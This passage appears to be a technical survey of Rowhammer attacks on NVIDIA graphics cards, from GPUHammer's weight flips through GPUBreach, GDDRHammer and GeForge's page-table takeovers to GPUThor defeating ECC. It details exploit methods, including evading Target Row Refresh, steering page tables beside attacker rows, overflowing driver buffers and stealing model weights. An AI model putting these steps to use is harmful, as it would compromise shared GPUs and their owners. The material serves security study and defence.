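The same procedure produced no flips on a laptop RTX 3080, which Lin and colleagues also list as a GDDR6 card, or on an A100 accelerator with stacked memory. Either card might have sturdier cells or a better sampler, but the team could not tell which. They tested few cards because manufacturers solder graphics memory to the board. They told SecurityWeek that testing more chips means buying more cards, which can cost thousands of dollars each. Their result therefore does not show how common the fault is, even among A6000s.

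The positions of the aggressor rows make the card harder to defend with guard rows. The team numbered the rows by timing reads. Hammering a row numbered two away from the victim could trigger the flip in all eight cases, while hammering the adjacent-numbered row could not in four of them. The physical order of the rows probably differs from this numbering, so an operator who used it to place one empty row on each side of the weights would still leave the most effective row available to an attacker.

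### One activation per refresh interval

GPUHammer activates each row in its pattern only once per refresh interval. With the GDDR6 standard's refresh window of 32 milliseconds and interval of 1.9 microseconds, this adds up to

$$\frac{32\ \text{ms}}{1.9\ \mu\text{s}} \approx 16{,}800$$

activations per window. The A6000 refreshes faster than the standard requires. Lin and colleagues measured an interval of 1.407 microseconds and a window of about 23 milliseconds. The faster refresh does not hinder this attack, because the card still sends about 16,400 refresh commands per window, only closer together, and the attacker still gets one activation per row for each of them.

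The weakest cell flipped after 12,300 activations, three-quarters of the maximum the attack could deliver. Five of the eight cells needed 15,000 or more, including one that needed 15,900, about 3% below that maximum.

Target Row Refresh keeps the margin this narrow. GPUHammer got no flips from patterns of 16 rows or fewer and consistent flips from 17 or more, so the sampler seems to track 16 rows per bank. The attack program could fit at most 24 activations into a refresh interval while staying in step with the refresh commands, too few for a second round over 17 or more rows. Without the sampler, an attacker could have divided all of those activations between two rows, giving each nearly 200,000 per refresh window, about 16 times what the weakest cell needed.

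If the sampler acted in every refresh interval, as the team believed, sending refresh commands 1.5 times as often would have defeated this pattern, because only about 16 activations would have fit between commands, one too few to overflow the sampler. The GPUThor measurements later showed that the sampler acts only once in about 72 intervals.

GPUHammer could not flip any cell that needs more than about 16,400 activations, so its eight flips came from only the weakest cells in those banks. If flips in GDDR6 increase with the sixth or seventh power of activations, as Kim and colleagues found in DDR3, doubling the activations per row would produce 64 to 128 times as many flips.

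### How a weight came to lie on a weak cell

In the attack Lin and colleagues describe, the attacker and victim take turns on one GPU. Each turn lasts 250 milliseconds by default, or about eleven refresh windows, which is long enough to flip a bit. Programs keep their memory between turns, so the attacker's rows stay beside the victim's.

After finding a weak cell, the attacker frees the small piece of memory that contains it and lets the victim's program take it. GPUHammer assumes that programs on the card get their memory through the RAPIDS Memory Manager, an allocator that NVIDIA endorses and many machine-learning programs use. RAPIDS immediately gives freed memory to the next request, in pieces as small as 256 bytes, or 128 FP16 weights. The attacker can therefore give up the weak cell and keep the rows around it. NVIDIA's standard allocator waits longer before reusing memory, and GPUHammer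 does not test the attack against it.

The attacker doesn't choose which weight is stored at the weak cell, but they know which bit of that weight will flip. PyTorch, which ran the networks, starts every FP16 weight at an even address, so a given cell always holds the same bit position of whichever weight is stored there. The attacker can therefore tell from the survey alone whether the cell is worth using.

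The team tried four of the six cells that flip from 0 to 1. Two lined up with the top exponent bit and the other two with mantissa bits. If weak cells were spread evenly over bit positions and directions, only about one in 32 could raise a top exponent bit, so finding two among eight was either luck or a sign that flips on this card favour certain positions. Seven of the eight cells were in the lowest bit or the top two bits of a byte. An attacker would need about 60 hours of hammering to find a useful cell at the observed rate, or about 20 days at one in 32.

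### Five classifiers and one flip

The attack targeted five standard image classifiers, trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet data and stored in FP16. The table gives the share of images for which each network's top prediction was correct, before the attack and after a flip in either an exponent or a mantissa bit.

| Network | Accuracy before (%) | After a flip in the top exponent bit (%) | After a flip in a mantissa bit (%) |
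|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66 | 0.10 | 56.64 |
| VGG16 | 72.22 | 0.08 | 72.20 |
| ResNet50 | 80.26 | 0.08 | 80.24 |
| DenseNet161 | 77.20 | 0.08 | 77.20 |
| InceptionV3 | 69.92 | 0.04 | 69.84 |

These are the worst results from 50 attempts per network. In each attempt the team moved the victim's memory by a random distance, so that the flip in the same cell changed a different weight. All 50 took about 30 minutes, and the attacker seldom needs that many. With one of the two exponent cells, the five networks lost an average of 20% of their original accuracy after two attempts and more than 99% after eight. This fits the simulations by Hong and colleagues, in which nearly half of the weights were vulnerable.

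The number format matters more than the choice of network. None of the eight cells lined up with the top exponent bit of a 32-bit floating-point (FP32) weight, although Lin and colleagues expect that a longer search would find one. They did not test 8-bit integer (INT8) networks, where one of the eight cells would hold a sign bit and three would hold the bit just below it. A single flip in either position rarely ruins a network.

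GPUHammer did not test its attack on a language model. Many language models use BF16, whose top exponent bit is in the same position as FP16's, so the two useful cells would work there too. Flipping that bit multiplies a typical weight by 2^128 in BF16, compared with 2^16 in FP16. Guo and colleagues broke such models with one flip, but they chose the weight, whereas GPUHammer's attacker has to use whichever weight lands on the cell. It is still unknown how often flipping this bit in a random weight would be enough.

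An operator who regularly ran a few test images would notice that a network's accuracy had dropped to 0.1%. Reloading the weights would repair the network, but the weak memory cell would still be there, and an attacker who still controlled the neighbouring rows could try to flip it again.

### Check bits without extra chips

Server memory modules store check bits on extra chips, which add to the price but don't reduce bandwidth. The A6000 has no such chips. Its twelve memory chips each supply 32 bits to a 384-bit connection, all of which carries ordinary data. So when an administrator switches on system-level ECC, the memory controller has to set aside part of the ordinary memory for check bits.

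Two check bytes for every 32 bytes of data add an overhead of 6.25%, half that of a server module. On a 48 GB card, the check bytes take up 3 GB, enough to hold about 1.6 billion FP16 weights, and leave 45 GB for programs. Lin and colleagues give the loss as 6.5% in the GPUHammer paper but as 6.25% on the project's website, and the website's figure matches the arithmetic.

This ratio is common where memory delivers data in 32-byte blocks. According to *Cerberus* (2026), LPDDR6 chips use the same 16 check bits per block for their on-chip SECDED code. *RangeGuard* (2026) gives the same figure for modern GPUs in general.

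The extra transfers are needed because the check bits are stored in a different part of memory from the data they protect. One 32-byte block of check bits covers 16 blocks of data, or 512 bytes. A program that reads a long run of data therefore needs one extra transfer for every 16, which takes up at least 1/17, or 5.9%, of the card's bandwidth. When a program reads single blocks scattered across memory, each read needs a second transfer unless the controller already has the right check bits, so the useful bandwidth can fall by half. The controller may also have to open another row to fetch the check bits.

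### What the A6000 loses with ECC on

Lin and colleagues measured the slowdown on their own card using NVIDIA's CUDA samples, which are small example programs for its GPUs, and MLPerf Inference, a standard benchmark that times trained networks as they process requests.

| What ECC takes | Loss on the A6000 |
|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 3 GB of 48 GB (6.25%) |
| Memory bandwidth | up to 12% |
| Speed of machine-learning programs | 3% to 10% |

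The bandwidth loss of up to 12% is about twice the theoretical minimum of 5.9%, so some of the extra transfers probably fetch check bits that the program does not fully use. Machine-learning programs lose less because they spend part of their time calculating instead of waiting for memory. A language model that serves one user at a time is likely to be near the upper end of the range, since it reads all its weights for every token and calculates fairly little with each one. However, it reads them in long runs, which ECC slows the least.

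ECC's slowdown of 3% to 10% is similar to that of the alternatives on DDR5, where activation counting and tripling the refresh rate each reduce performance by about 8%. Lin and colleagues called the overhead of ECC reasonable. But the overhead remains even when nobody is attacking, and ECC adds little protection against Rowhammer on a card with one trusted user. The lost memory can matter more than the lost speed. A model that just fits into 48 GB will not fit into 45 GB, so its owner must use a smaller number format or a second card.

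This explains why ECC is off by default on cards like the A6000. An administrator can turn it on with one command and a restart, but people who rent a card do not always have that choice. In their later work on GPUThor, Lin and colleagues rented three other workstation models from a cloud provider that offered no way to enable ECC. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, customers can switch ECC off from inside their own virtual machines, so a provider that relies on ECC to protect customers from one another has to check the setting on each card, preferably before every new customer.

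### NVIDIA's notice of July 2025

Lin and colleagues reported the flaw to NVIDIA on 15 January 2025 and later told Amazon, Microsoft and Google. NVIDIA confirmed it and asked the researchers to hold back their code until 12 August. NVIDIA published its own advice on 9 July, according to IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025), which relays a news report to a mailing list for research computing. NVIDIA pointed out that the attack was on an A6000 "where System-Level ECC was not enabled."

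NVIDIA's *Security Notice* (2025) says it responds to customers' questions and calls Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue". The Hacker News (2025) quotes NVIDIA as saying that the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design specification and system settings. That is fair, since the three cards in the study gave very different results, but it does not tell owners how vulnerable a particular card is.

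The advice itself was to make sure that system-level ECC is on. Sims, in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, lists the workstation and data-centre products it covers:

- Blackwell and Hopper, the newest generations at the time
- Ada and Ampere, the latter including the A6000
- Turing and Volta, which are older
- Jetson, a line of small computers for robots and other devices

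The team had shown flips on only one of these products, so most of the list is a precaution. Blackwell and Hopper cards with error correction inside the memory chips turn it on automatically. Owners of earlier models have to check the setting themselves, either from the machine's operating system or through the separate controller that manages the server board. The controller suits cloud providers better because it does not depend on software that the customer controls.

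SecurityWeek reported that NVIDIA says system-level ECC can prevent the attacks. This was correct for GPUHammer, since all eight flips were single-bit. OSG's *NVIDIA GPUThor Rowhammer Security Guidance* (2026), a bulletin to security contacts at research-computing sites, also reports that the researchers found ECC had stopped GPUHammer. Sims added that the attack was not known to be in use outside the laboratory.

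Lin and colleagues note on their website that ECC does not remove the underlying defect in the memory, and that removing it would require redesigning GDDR6 with something like the activation counters in newer DDR5 chips.

### How much room ECC had left

Newer GPUs have on-die ECC, built into the memory chips, which hides single flips. Lin and colleagues already warned in the GPUHammer paper that it could corrupt data further "if more than two bit-flips occur within the same code word". Their warning was about on-die ECC, not the system-level ECC that NVIDIA was recommending, but the same limit applies to any SECDED code.

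The chance that three flips would go undetected on a graphics card depends on its error-correcting code, which outsiders have had to infer. *RangeGuard* describes two designs that use 16 check bits per 32 bytes. One is SECDED over the whole block. Its codeword has 272 bits, and so 272 possible single-bit errors, while the 16 checks can give 65,536 different results. The decoder reports about 99.6% of larger errors, because their results match no single-bit error. If the code has an overall parity check, like the small one worked by hand, three flips can only produce results with odd parity, so they would go undetected in about 0.8% of cases rather than 0.4%. The other design repairs any errors within one byte.

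| Possible code | Two flips in one codeword | Three flips in one codeword |
|---|---|---|
| SECDED over 32 bytes | always reported | wrong repair in about 0.4% to 0.8% of cases |
| Byte-repairing code over 32 bytes | repaired if in one byte, otherwise a wrong repair about one time in eight | wrong repair about one time in eight if in three bytes |
| One check byte for every 16 bytes, as the GPUThor paper assumes | some wrong repairs | wrong repair in about half of cases or more |

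Every figure except the 99.6% is an estimate that assumes errors are spread evenly over the possible check results. The figures for three flips differ by a factor of more than a hundred, so an owner cannot tell from the label "SECDED" how safe a card is once several bits flip in the same codeword.

If the roughly 770 weak cells on the card GPUHammer attacked are scattered at random over its 1.6 billion 32-byte blocks, the chance that any block contains two of them is about one in 5,500. An attack would have to expose about 75 times as many weak cells before two were likely to fall in the same block, and about 3,000 times as many before three were.

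That safety margin depends on hammering intensity. By the DDR3 rule, doubling the activations per row would be about enough to produce the first pair of flips, and a pair that the code detects stops every program on an Ampere card. Three or four times as many activations would be enough for the first triple. GPUHammer gave each row one activation per refresh interval, so the margin depended on nobody finding a way to deliver several. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the Toronto researchers found a way within about a year.

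## GPUBreach: corrupting page tables instead of weights

The attacker in GPUHammer could corrupt only whichever weight landed on the weak cell, and could do little except ruin the network. A flip in a page table gives the attacker much more control. In GPUBreach, Lin and colleagues used one flipped bit to gain read and write access to all the memory of an NVIDIA RTX A6000, in under 20 seconds once they had found a suitable weak cell. The attacker's program can then overwrite the weights with ordinary writes, which ECC accepts as valid data.

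Two other teams independently reached similar results with attacks called GDDRHammer and GeForge. All three teams presented their work at the same security conference in May 2026.

### Why a page table is a better target than a weight

NVIDIA's driver, which runs with the operating system's privileges, gives each program on a GPU its own page tables. Only these tables separate programs that take turns on a card, yet they are stored in the same GDDR6 memory as the data.

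A page table entry for a small page takes eight bytes and holds the page's physical address and some flags. The flags indicate, for example, whether the program may write to the page and whether the page is in the GPU's memory or the host computer's. A flip in the address part of one of the attacker's own entries gives their program access to a different page. If that page holds more of the attacker's page table entries, the attacker can edit those entries to point anywhere in the card's memory.

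A much larger share of bit flips is useful in an attack on page tables than in an attack on weights. Lin and colleagues count 27 of the 64 bits in a page table entry as suitable, while only about one flip in 32 reliably does great damage in FP16 weights.

Defences that cover only the weights do not prevent this attack. DNN-Defender would move the attacker's changes along with the weights, and DRAM-Locker guards only the rows next to the weights. ECC can repair the original flip in the page table, but it cannot correct the attacker's changes to the weights, because they are made with normal writes. A checksum over the weights would still reveal these changes.

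### What each step gets past

Lin and colleagues ran the attack on an A6000 with 48 GB of Samsung memory and ECC switched off. They defend this setting by reporting that two cloud providers rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default.

The attacker first searches the card for weak memory cells. Hammering six banks produced 34 flips, nine of them in positions that suit the attack. Each bank took three and a half hours, including the time to map it, so each usable flip took about 2.3 hours, which the paper rounds up to three.

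| Obstacle | How the attack gets past it |
|---|---|
| Target Row Refresh protects rows beside busy ones | GPUHammer's patterns overwhelm the sampler |
| The driver puts page tables 64 to 128 MB away from user data | Only the first 2 MB region is separate; once it fills, new regions come from the same pool as user data |
| Filling that region with the usual 2 MB pages would take about 256 GB of data | Smaller pages need more table space, so 1 GB of data is enough |
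| The driver does not announce new page tables | When the card is full, the driver has to move data out to make room, and the delay is measurable |
| A corrupted entry may point to a page that the attacker does not own | The attacker rearranges the mappings and hammers again; 44% of attempts succeed |

Target Row Refresh is the only one of these obstacles that manufacturers designed to stop Rowhammer. The separate region for page tables offers limited protection because the driver stops confining page tables to it once it fills up. Given the 256 GB figure, that seemed unlikely on a 48 GB card until the team found a way to make the driver use smaller pages.

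After a successful flip, the attacker frees the page that the corrupted entry now points to and gets a new page table placed there. The whole sequence took 17 seconds on average. It works whether programs take turns on the GPU or run at the same time under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service.

### Altered code, copied weights and stolen keys

Write access to the whole card already lets an attacker overwrite weights, so Lin and colleagues instead changed the code that multiplies them. NVIDIA's cuBLAS library does this arithmetic for many networks, and its instructions sit in GPU memory while a model runs. The team replaced one branch instruction, where the program chooses between two paths, with an instruction that does nothing.

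The same change reduced the accuracy of all five image classifiers used in the GPUHammer study from between 57% and 80% to between 0.10% and 0.12%. Running time changed by less than 7%. Picking branches at random found nothing useful in 1,000 attempts over 24 hours, but a systematic search through 5,436 branches took less than two hours. An attacker can do this search in advance with a public model if they know which versions of PyTorch and cuBLAS the victim uses.

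Lin and colleagues call this stealthier than changing weights. Integrity checks are less likely to catch it, because every weight is still correct and users cannot inspect the code on the GPU, but a few test images would still expose its effect on the results. Reloading the weights would not help, because the altered instruction would still be there. The operator would have to reload the library, most simply by restarting the program.

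Read access also lets an attacker steal a private model. The team copied the memory of language models with about 7 billion weights (some 16 GB) in around a minute and a half. As a test, they compared simple statistics of each layer with those of known base models. The similarity score was between 0.97 and 1.00 for the correct family, but Mistral models also scored 0.94 against Llama 2, so the margin was sometimes narrow. An attacker with a full copy of the weights has little need for this comparison, and could also use the copy for DeepHammer's search, which requires knowledge of the weights.

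The third demonstration recovered secret keys from cuPQC, NVIDIA's library for encryption meant to resist quantum computers. Each key stays in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds, and the attacker captured the key in 44 of 1,000 key exchanges. Reviewers for the conference considered the key theft and the damage to models less important than the access that made both possible. They noted that the team had shown real bit flips and a full compromise on only one GPU.

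### From the graphics card to the host

A GPU can read and write parts of the host computer's memory without going through the CPU. Setting one flag in a page table entry makes it point to the host's memory instead of the card's. An attacker who controls the entries can therefore set that flag and try to access that memory.

The standard defence is the input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which sits between devices and main memory and restricts each device to the regions assigned to it. A compromised GPU can access all of the host's memory if the IOMMU is off. With the IOMMU on, the GPU can still access the buffers that the driver shares with it for communication.

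Lin and colleagues attacked the driver through those buffers. Trusted components on the GPU normally write the messages there, and the driver uses many of the values without checking them. An attacker who controls the GPU can replace a message with one that has a false length. The driver then copies more data than it has room for and overwrites its own records, which lets the attacker change chosen locations in the operating system's memory. The team used this to gain administrator rights on the host. They found dozens of places where the driver uses GPU data without checking it.

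This step requires the attacker to know where the operating system keeps certain data, which the paper assumes they learn through a separate leak. The attack also breaks the GPU's communication with the driver, so the card needs a reset afterwards, which an operator might notice. The driver flaw is not specific to the A6000. The team reproduced the host attack on a laptop RTX 3080 and an L4 server card, though they simulated the bit flips because hammering had produced none on either card.

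An attacker with administrator rights can bypass most of the remaining protection for weights. The attacker can alter the model file on disk, so that reloading it installs the damaged version, or change the program that verifies the checksum.

GPUBreach matters even on a single-user machine, where ECC had seemed to add little. Any program that can run code on the GPU may be able to take over the computer, so ECC is worth its overhead unless the owner trusts every program that uses the card.

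### GDDRHammer and GeForge

Hu, Brown and colleagues tested 25 cards from NVIDIA's Ampere and Ada generations in *GDDRHammer*. Nearly all the A6000s were vulnerable, which answers the objection that GPUHammer might have found an unusually weak card. Their attack averaged 129 flips per bank, compared with two in GPUHammer.

Most of that gain came from hammering a victim row from both sides. GPUHammer could hammer from only one side because the row numbers that an attacker can work out do not follow the physical order. Hu and colleagues found the true neighbours by testing which rows could flip a known weak cell. The neighbours' row numbers were between one and seven away from the victim's. Hammering from both sides without careful timing was less effective than hammering from one, because Target Row Refresh detected the pair more reliably.

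At 129 flips per bank, an A6000 with 384 banks would have about 50,000 weak cells. If they were scattered at random, roughly one 32-byte block on the card would contain two of them, and a block with three would be very unlikely. ECC would still have stopped this attack almost everywhere, but by a much smaller margin than against GPUHammer.

In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues attacked the RTX 3060, a common desktop card, by activating some memory rows much more often than others. They corrupted an entry in the page directory, one level above the page tables, so that it pointed to a fake page table they had prepared. Tom's Hardware's *New GeForge and GDDRHammer attacks can fully infiltrate your system* gives the exact flip counts for both cards.

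| | GPUBreach | GDDRHammer | GeForge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards with reported flips | one RTX A6000 | nearly all A6000s in a test of 25 cards | RTX 3060 and RTX A6000 |
| Flips | 34 in six banks | 129 per bank on average | 1,171 on the 3060, 202 on the A6000 |
| What the flip corrupts | page table entry | page table entry | page directory entry |
| Access to all GPU memory | yes | yes | yes |
| Control of the host with the IOMMU off | yes | yes | yes |
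| Control of the host with the IOMMU on | yes, through the driver | no | no |

The flip counts can't be used to rank the attacks, because GDDRHammer's is a rate per bank and GeForge's are totals. The attacks differ most clearly in the last row. Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) relays that the first two attacks can reach the host only if the IOMMU is off, which is the default BIOS setting. In *New Rowhammer attacks give complete control of machines running Nvidia GPUs* (2026), Andrew Kwong, a co-author of GDDRHammer, attributes that default to compatibility and the overhead of translating addresses.

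Turning on the IOMMU does not protect the weights in any of these attacks, because it guards only the host's memory. By the time an attacker tries to reach that memory from the GPU, they already control everything on the card.

### Isolating page tables, code and driver data

Placement defences have to protect page tables as carefully as weights. Even with guard rows around a model, an attacker could compromise it if the driver put a page table next to the attacker's data. Siloz already protects page tables on ordinary servers by keeping the ones that confine virtual machines in their own protected rows.

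Isolating page tables takes much less memory than isolating weights. Mapping all 48 GB of an A6000 once takes 384 KB of entries with 2 MB pages, or about 96 MB (0.2% of the card) with the smallest pages. Hu and colleagues found in their tests that rows more than 20 row numbers from the victim never caused flips. Leaving 20 empty rows on either side of a contiguous block in every bank would take another 30 MB. These figures are rough, and the distance would need checking on other cards. The driver would also have to stop allocating page tables when the reserved space ran out, because the current driver then places them among user data.

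Lin and colleagues recommend permanent separation of this kind, but it leaves one gap. The GPU reads page tables automatically whenever it translates an address, and the PTHammer attack used such reads to hammer memory on CPUs. In theory, reads of one page table could flip bits in others stored nearby, although the GPU's slower memory accesses make this harder.

GPU code also needs protection, but it can share a guarded block with the weights because the same program uses both. To protect its own data, the driver has to copy each GPU message into private memory and check the copy before using it. Moving the driver's buffers away from an attacker's rows would not help, because the host attack flips no bits in them.

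Other proposals make the page-table attack harder without removing its cause:

- Disabling unified memory, the feature that lets a GPU and its host share addresses, blocks GPUBreach's way of placing page tables. Some programs depend on it, however, and GDDRHammer broke the separation through the ordinary memory allocator.
- Restricting small pages raises the memory needed for the attack by 16 to 256 times, but can make access to shared memory up to 256 times slower.
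- A keyed checksum on each page table entry would let the hardware reject a changed one, regardless of how many bits had flipped. Lin and colleagues say this would stop their attack completely. It would need new hardware, and it would not protect weights from direct flips.

The available remedies are mostly changes to settings, such as enabling ECC. *GPU Memory Exploits*, the joint website of the GDDRHammer and GeForge teams, calls ECC a temporary solution. NVIDIA's notice recommended it for workstation and data-centre products, so owners of gaming cards such as the 3060 may not have that option. GPUThor, a later attack also by Lin and colleagues, achieved the same takeover with ECC on. According to The Next Web, they think a full fix needs stronger error correction or activation counting in future GPU memory.

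Lin and colleagues reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA on 11 November 2025, and later to Google, Amazon and Microsoft. Google paid them a $600 bounty. NVIDIA replied that it might update its Rowhammer notice, and seven months later *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (University of Toronto, 2026) still described NVIDIA's response that way.

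## GPUThor: defeating error correction on a graphics card

Turning on ECC would have repaired nearly every flip that GPUHammer, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge produced. GPUThor, which Lin and colleagues describe in a paper for the November 2026 ACM CCS security conference, is the first Rowhammer attack to succeed on a graphics card with ECC on. It flips so many bits that two or three sometimes fall in the same codeword, which is more than a SECDED code can repair. On an RTX A6000 with ECC enabled, Lin and colleagues crashed the card about once an hour and used an ordinary program to gain full control of the host computer.

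### More activations for the aggressor rows

GPUHammer opened aggressor and decoy rows equally often. Blacksmith had shown on DDR4 that attacks work much better when they open the aggressors more often than the decoys. Two features of graphics cards made this hard to copy.

To save bandwidth, a GPU's memory controller may merge requests for the same row that several threads make at nearly the same time. It then opens the row only once, so repeated requests do not cause repeated activations. Lin and colleagues timed different arrangements of threads until they found some whose requests the card does not merge. They suspect that merging also weakened GeForge, which was reported to use an uneven access pattern but produced about as few flips on the A6000 as GPUHammer's even pattern.

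Attackers also did not know when the chip's sampler acts, and earlier work had assumed that it does so in every refresh interval. To test this, the team hammered a cell known to be weak with patterns of different lengths. The lengths that flipped it reliably all divided evenly into 72 intervals, and almost nothing longer than 36 intervals worked. They concluded that the chip makes its protective refreshes about once every 72 intervals, or every 0.1 milliseconds on the A6000. That leaves many intervals in which an attacker can use more activations on the aggressors.

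GPUThor averages 6.6 aggressor activations per refresh interval, or about 110,000 per refresh window. The weakest cell the team found on the A6000 flips after 12,300, so the attack has about nine times as many activations as it needs. GPUHammer had only a third more than it needed. To protect that cell by refresh alone, the card would have to refresh about nine times as often.

Target Row Refresh still limits the attack. Flips stopped when the aggressors received more than about seven of the 24 activations in an interval, and splitting the activations between the two sides of the victim made no difference. The team tentatively suggests that the chip refreshes a victim once its neighbours account for about a third of all activations in the 72-interval cycle. If so, GPUThor is already close to the limit of this kind of pattern, and a stronger attack would need a new way to evade the sampler.

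### One campaign with ECC off and one with ECC on

The paper gives two sets of measurements, and some press reports mix them. With ECC off, the team hammered four banks for 24 hours each on four workstation cards. With ECC on, they could test only the A6000, because they rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that did not let customers enable ECC.

| | ECC off | ECC on |
|---|---|---|
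| Cards | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | A6000 |
| Memory hammered | four banks per card | four banks |
| Isolated flips | 73,000 to 378,000 per GB | repaired by the card |
| Two flips close together | 387 pairs within 16 bytes | 94 uncorrectable errors |
| Three flips close together | 2 triples within 16 bytes, both on the A5000 | 1 silent corruption |

The Next Web mixes the campaigns, giving the 387 pairs and two triples as results with ECC on. It also reports that the attack took over the host on all four cards with ECC enabled, which the team showed only on the A6000. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) keeps the campaigns separate but describes a smaller test with ECC on, in which one bank had 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption in a day. Those figures probably come from an earlier version of the paper.

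With ECC off, GPUThor induced 143 times as many flips as GPUHammer on the same banks of the A5000, and 2,602 times as many on the A6000. Both gains are well below what Kim and colleagues' DDR3 results would predict. They found that flips grew with about the sixth power of the number of activations, which implies a gain of about 80,000 times for 6.6 times as many activations.

A card's hammer threshold was a poor guide to how many of its bits flipped, because it measures only how many activations the weakest cell needs, not how many other cells are almost as weak. The A5000 had the highest threshold, at 15,800 activations, but also by far the most flips.

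GPUThor cut the time needed to find a usable flip and take over a card through its page tables from 21.9 hours with GPUHammer's pattern to 1.1 minutes on an A6000 with ECC off. An attack on weights would speed up in the same way. The A6000 gave about 1,500 flips an hour with the best data pattern. If one flip in 32 can raise the top exponent bit of an FP16 weight, an attacker would find a useful cell about every 77 seconds, compared with about every 60 hours in the GPUHammer tests.

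### Why density defeats SECDED

SECDED's protection depends on how often weak cells fall in the same codeword. Suppose weak cells are scattered at random, with an average of $m$ flips in each 16-byte word. When $m$ is small, the share of words with exactly two flips is close to $m^2/2$, and the share with three is close to $m^3/6$. Ten times as many flips therefore produce about a hundred times as many words with two flips and a thousand times as many with three.

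On the A6000, the four banks hold 512 MB, or about 33.6 million words, and had 57,247 flips. That makes $m$ about 0.0017, and the expected number of pairs is

$$33{,}554{,}432 \times \frac{0.0017061^2}{2} \approx 49 .$$

The team found 53. The table repeats the calculation for each card. The expected numbers are estimates from the published flip counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Card | Flips in four banks | Average flips per word ($m$) | Pairs expected | Pairs found | Triples expected | Triples found |
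|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A4000 | 18,192 | 0.0011 | 10 | 13 | 0.004 | 0 |
| A4500 | 18,756 | 0.0011 | 10 | 15 | 0.004 | 0 |
| A5000 | 94,389 | 0.0056 | 266 | 306 | 0.5 | 2 |
| A6000 | 57,247 | 0.0017 | 49 | 53 | 0.03 | 0 |

Random scatter explains most of the pairs, since an attack that flips this many bits will produce pairs by chance, without targeting. The counts are all a little higher than expected, partly because weaker banks contribute more than their share of pairs.

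The triples fit less well. Both of the A5000's triples fell within 8 bytes, which would happen by chance only about one time in 16. The A6000 produced its silent corruption with ECC on, although the estimate was only 0.03 triples for four banks. With so few cases, the cause could be slight clustering of weak cells or luck.

If the other banks resemble the four tested, an entire A6000 has about 4,700 words in which two bits can flip at once and about three in which three bits can. An A5000 would have about 25,000 words of the first kind and 50 of the second. At GPUHammer's flip density, even one word with two flips was very unlikely on an entire card, so ECC was a sound defence until the density rose about 7,000-fold.

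### What the card does with several flips at once

NVIDIA does not publish its error-correcting code, so Lin and colleagues inferred how it works from the A6000's behaviour. They noted when the card reported a correction or an uncorrectable error, then changed the stored data one bit at a time to find which cells had flipped.

The 94 uncorrectable errors all involved at least two flips within 32 bytes. The card tried to repair the damaged data and changed more bits, so a program that read the data found between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about five on average. The positions of the extra errors depended only on the positions of the original flips, not on the data.

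In the silent corruption, three cells flipped and the card treated the result as a single-bit error. It changed a fourth bit, counted the event as a successful correction and let the program continue. The small code worked through by hand earlier fails in the same way.

In a few cases, the team also saw the card correct two flips in the same 32 bytes. They concluded that the 32 bytes are split into two non-contiguous halves, each with its own SECDED code and 8 check bits.

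This conclusion needs some caution, because 8 check bits are too few for full SECDED over 16 bytes, so some pairs of flips must look like a single flip. In the most obvious layout, as many bits as possible are assigned patterns with an odd number of failing checks. The decoder would then wrongly "repair" about one pair in six, and the campaign should have produced about 19 silent corruptions from pairs alongside the 94 reported errors. The paper reports one silent corruption, which came from three flips.

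Two other details also fit poorly. An ordinary SECDED decoder changes at most one bit in each codeword, so two decoders could not turn two flips into 13 wrong bits. The number of uncorrectable errors is closer to the 102 pairs the team found within 32 bytes on the A6000 with ECC off than to the 53 within 16 bytes. This is weak evidence, because the number of pairs differed fivefold between banks. But a code that repaired only one bit in 32 bytes does not fit either, because it would not have fixed two flips at once.

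The uncertainty matters most for silent corruption. Depending on the error-correcting code, the card may mistake half or more of all triple flips for single flips, or fewer than one in a hundred. One observed event is too few to determine the rate, since it is compatible with a true average anywhere from about 0.03 to more than 5 per four banks.

### Hourly crashes and retired rows

Hammering the A6000 with ECC on caused 23.5 uncorrectable errors per bank per day, about one an hour, and each of them put the card out of use until the team reset it. Lin and colleagues cite a study of GPU clusters that found an average recovery time of 0.3 hours for a whole machine. The card would then be out of service for

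$$\frac{0.3}{1.02 + 0.3} \approx 22.7\%$$

of the time, or about five and a half hours a day. They estimate that an A5000 would crash every 20 minutes, which by the same formula would cost almost half of its time. For a model server, every crash also means loading the weights again and losing whatever answers were in progress.

These estimates assume the attacker restarts the attack immediately after each reset, about 18 times a day. A cloud provider that noticed the pattern could exclude whoever was running a program at every crash, but on a shared card the other customers' programs would have been running too.

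To prevent repeated errors, the card responds to each uncorrectable error by permanently replacing the affected row with a spare at the next reset. This works well for worn-out rows, but each bank has only eight spares. The A6000 raised its failure flag on the ninth error in a bank, after 18 hours of hammering. From then on, the card can't replace faulty rows in that bank, so an attacker can trigger the same errors after every reset without a new search. Crashes were hourly during the search and could be much more frequent afterwards.

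Under NVIDIA's policy, a card with this flag qualifies for replacement. Lin and colleagues point out that dishonest owners could hammer their own cards to get free replacements.

### Taking over the host with ECC on

The team's other attack corrupts page tables, as GPUBreach does, but needs flips that ECC cannot repair. It starts with a search for codewords that contain two or three weak cells. Like the ECCploit team, Lin and colleagues exposed the cells one at a time, so that the card repaired each flip and never crashed. The search took about four days on the A6000, and the attack itself then took less than two minutes.

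The silent corruption was easier to exploit. The card treated it as a repaired error, so the attacker's program kept running and gained access to all of the card's memory. The team then gained administrator rights on the host through the driver flaws that GPUBreach had exploited, even with the IOMMU (the unit that limits a device's access to host memory) turned on.

When an uncorrectable error occurs, the driver ends all programs, which should prevent harm, but this takes about 10 milliseconds. During that time, programs already running on the GPU can still read the corrupted data, and the GPU still uses a corrupted page table entry to translate addresses. The team needed less than one millisecond to change the attacking program's privileges in the host's memory, and the change remained after the card crashed. Of the 94 uncorrectable errors, 26 had flips in positions suitable for this attack.

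| | Silent corruption | Uncorrectable error |
|---|---|---|
| Flips in one codeword | three | two |
| Usable cases on the A6000 | 1 of 1 | 26 of 94 |
| Time before the card stops | no limit | about 10 milliseconds |
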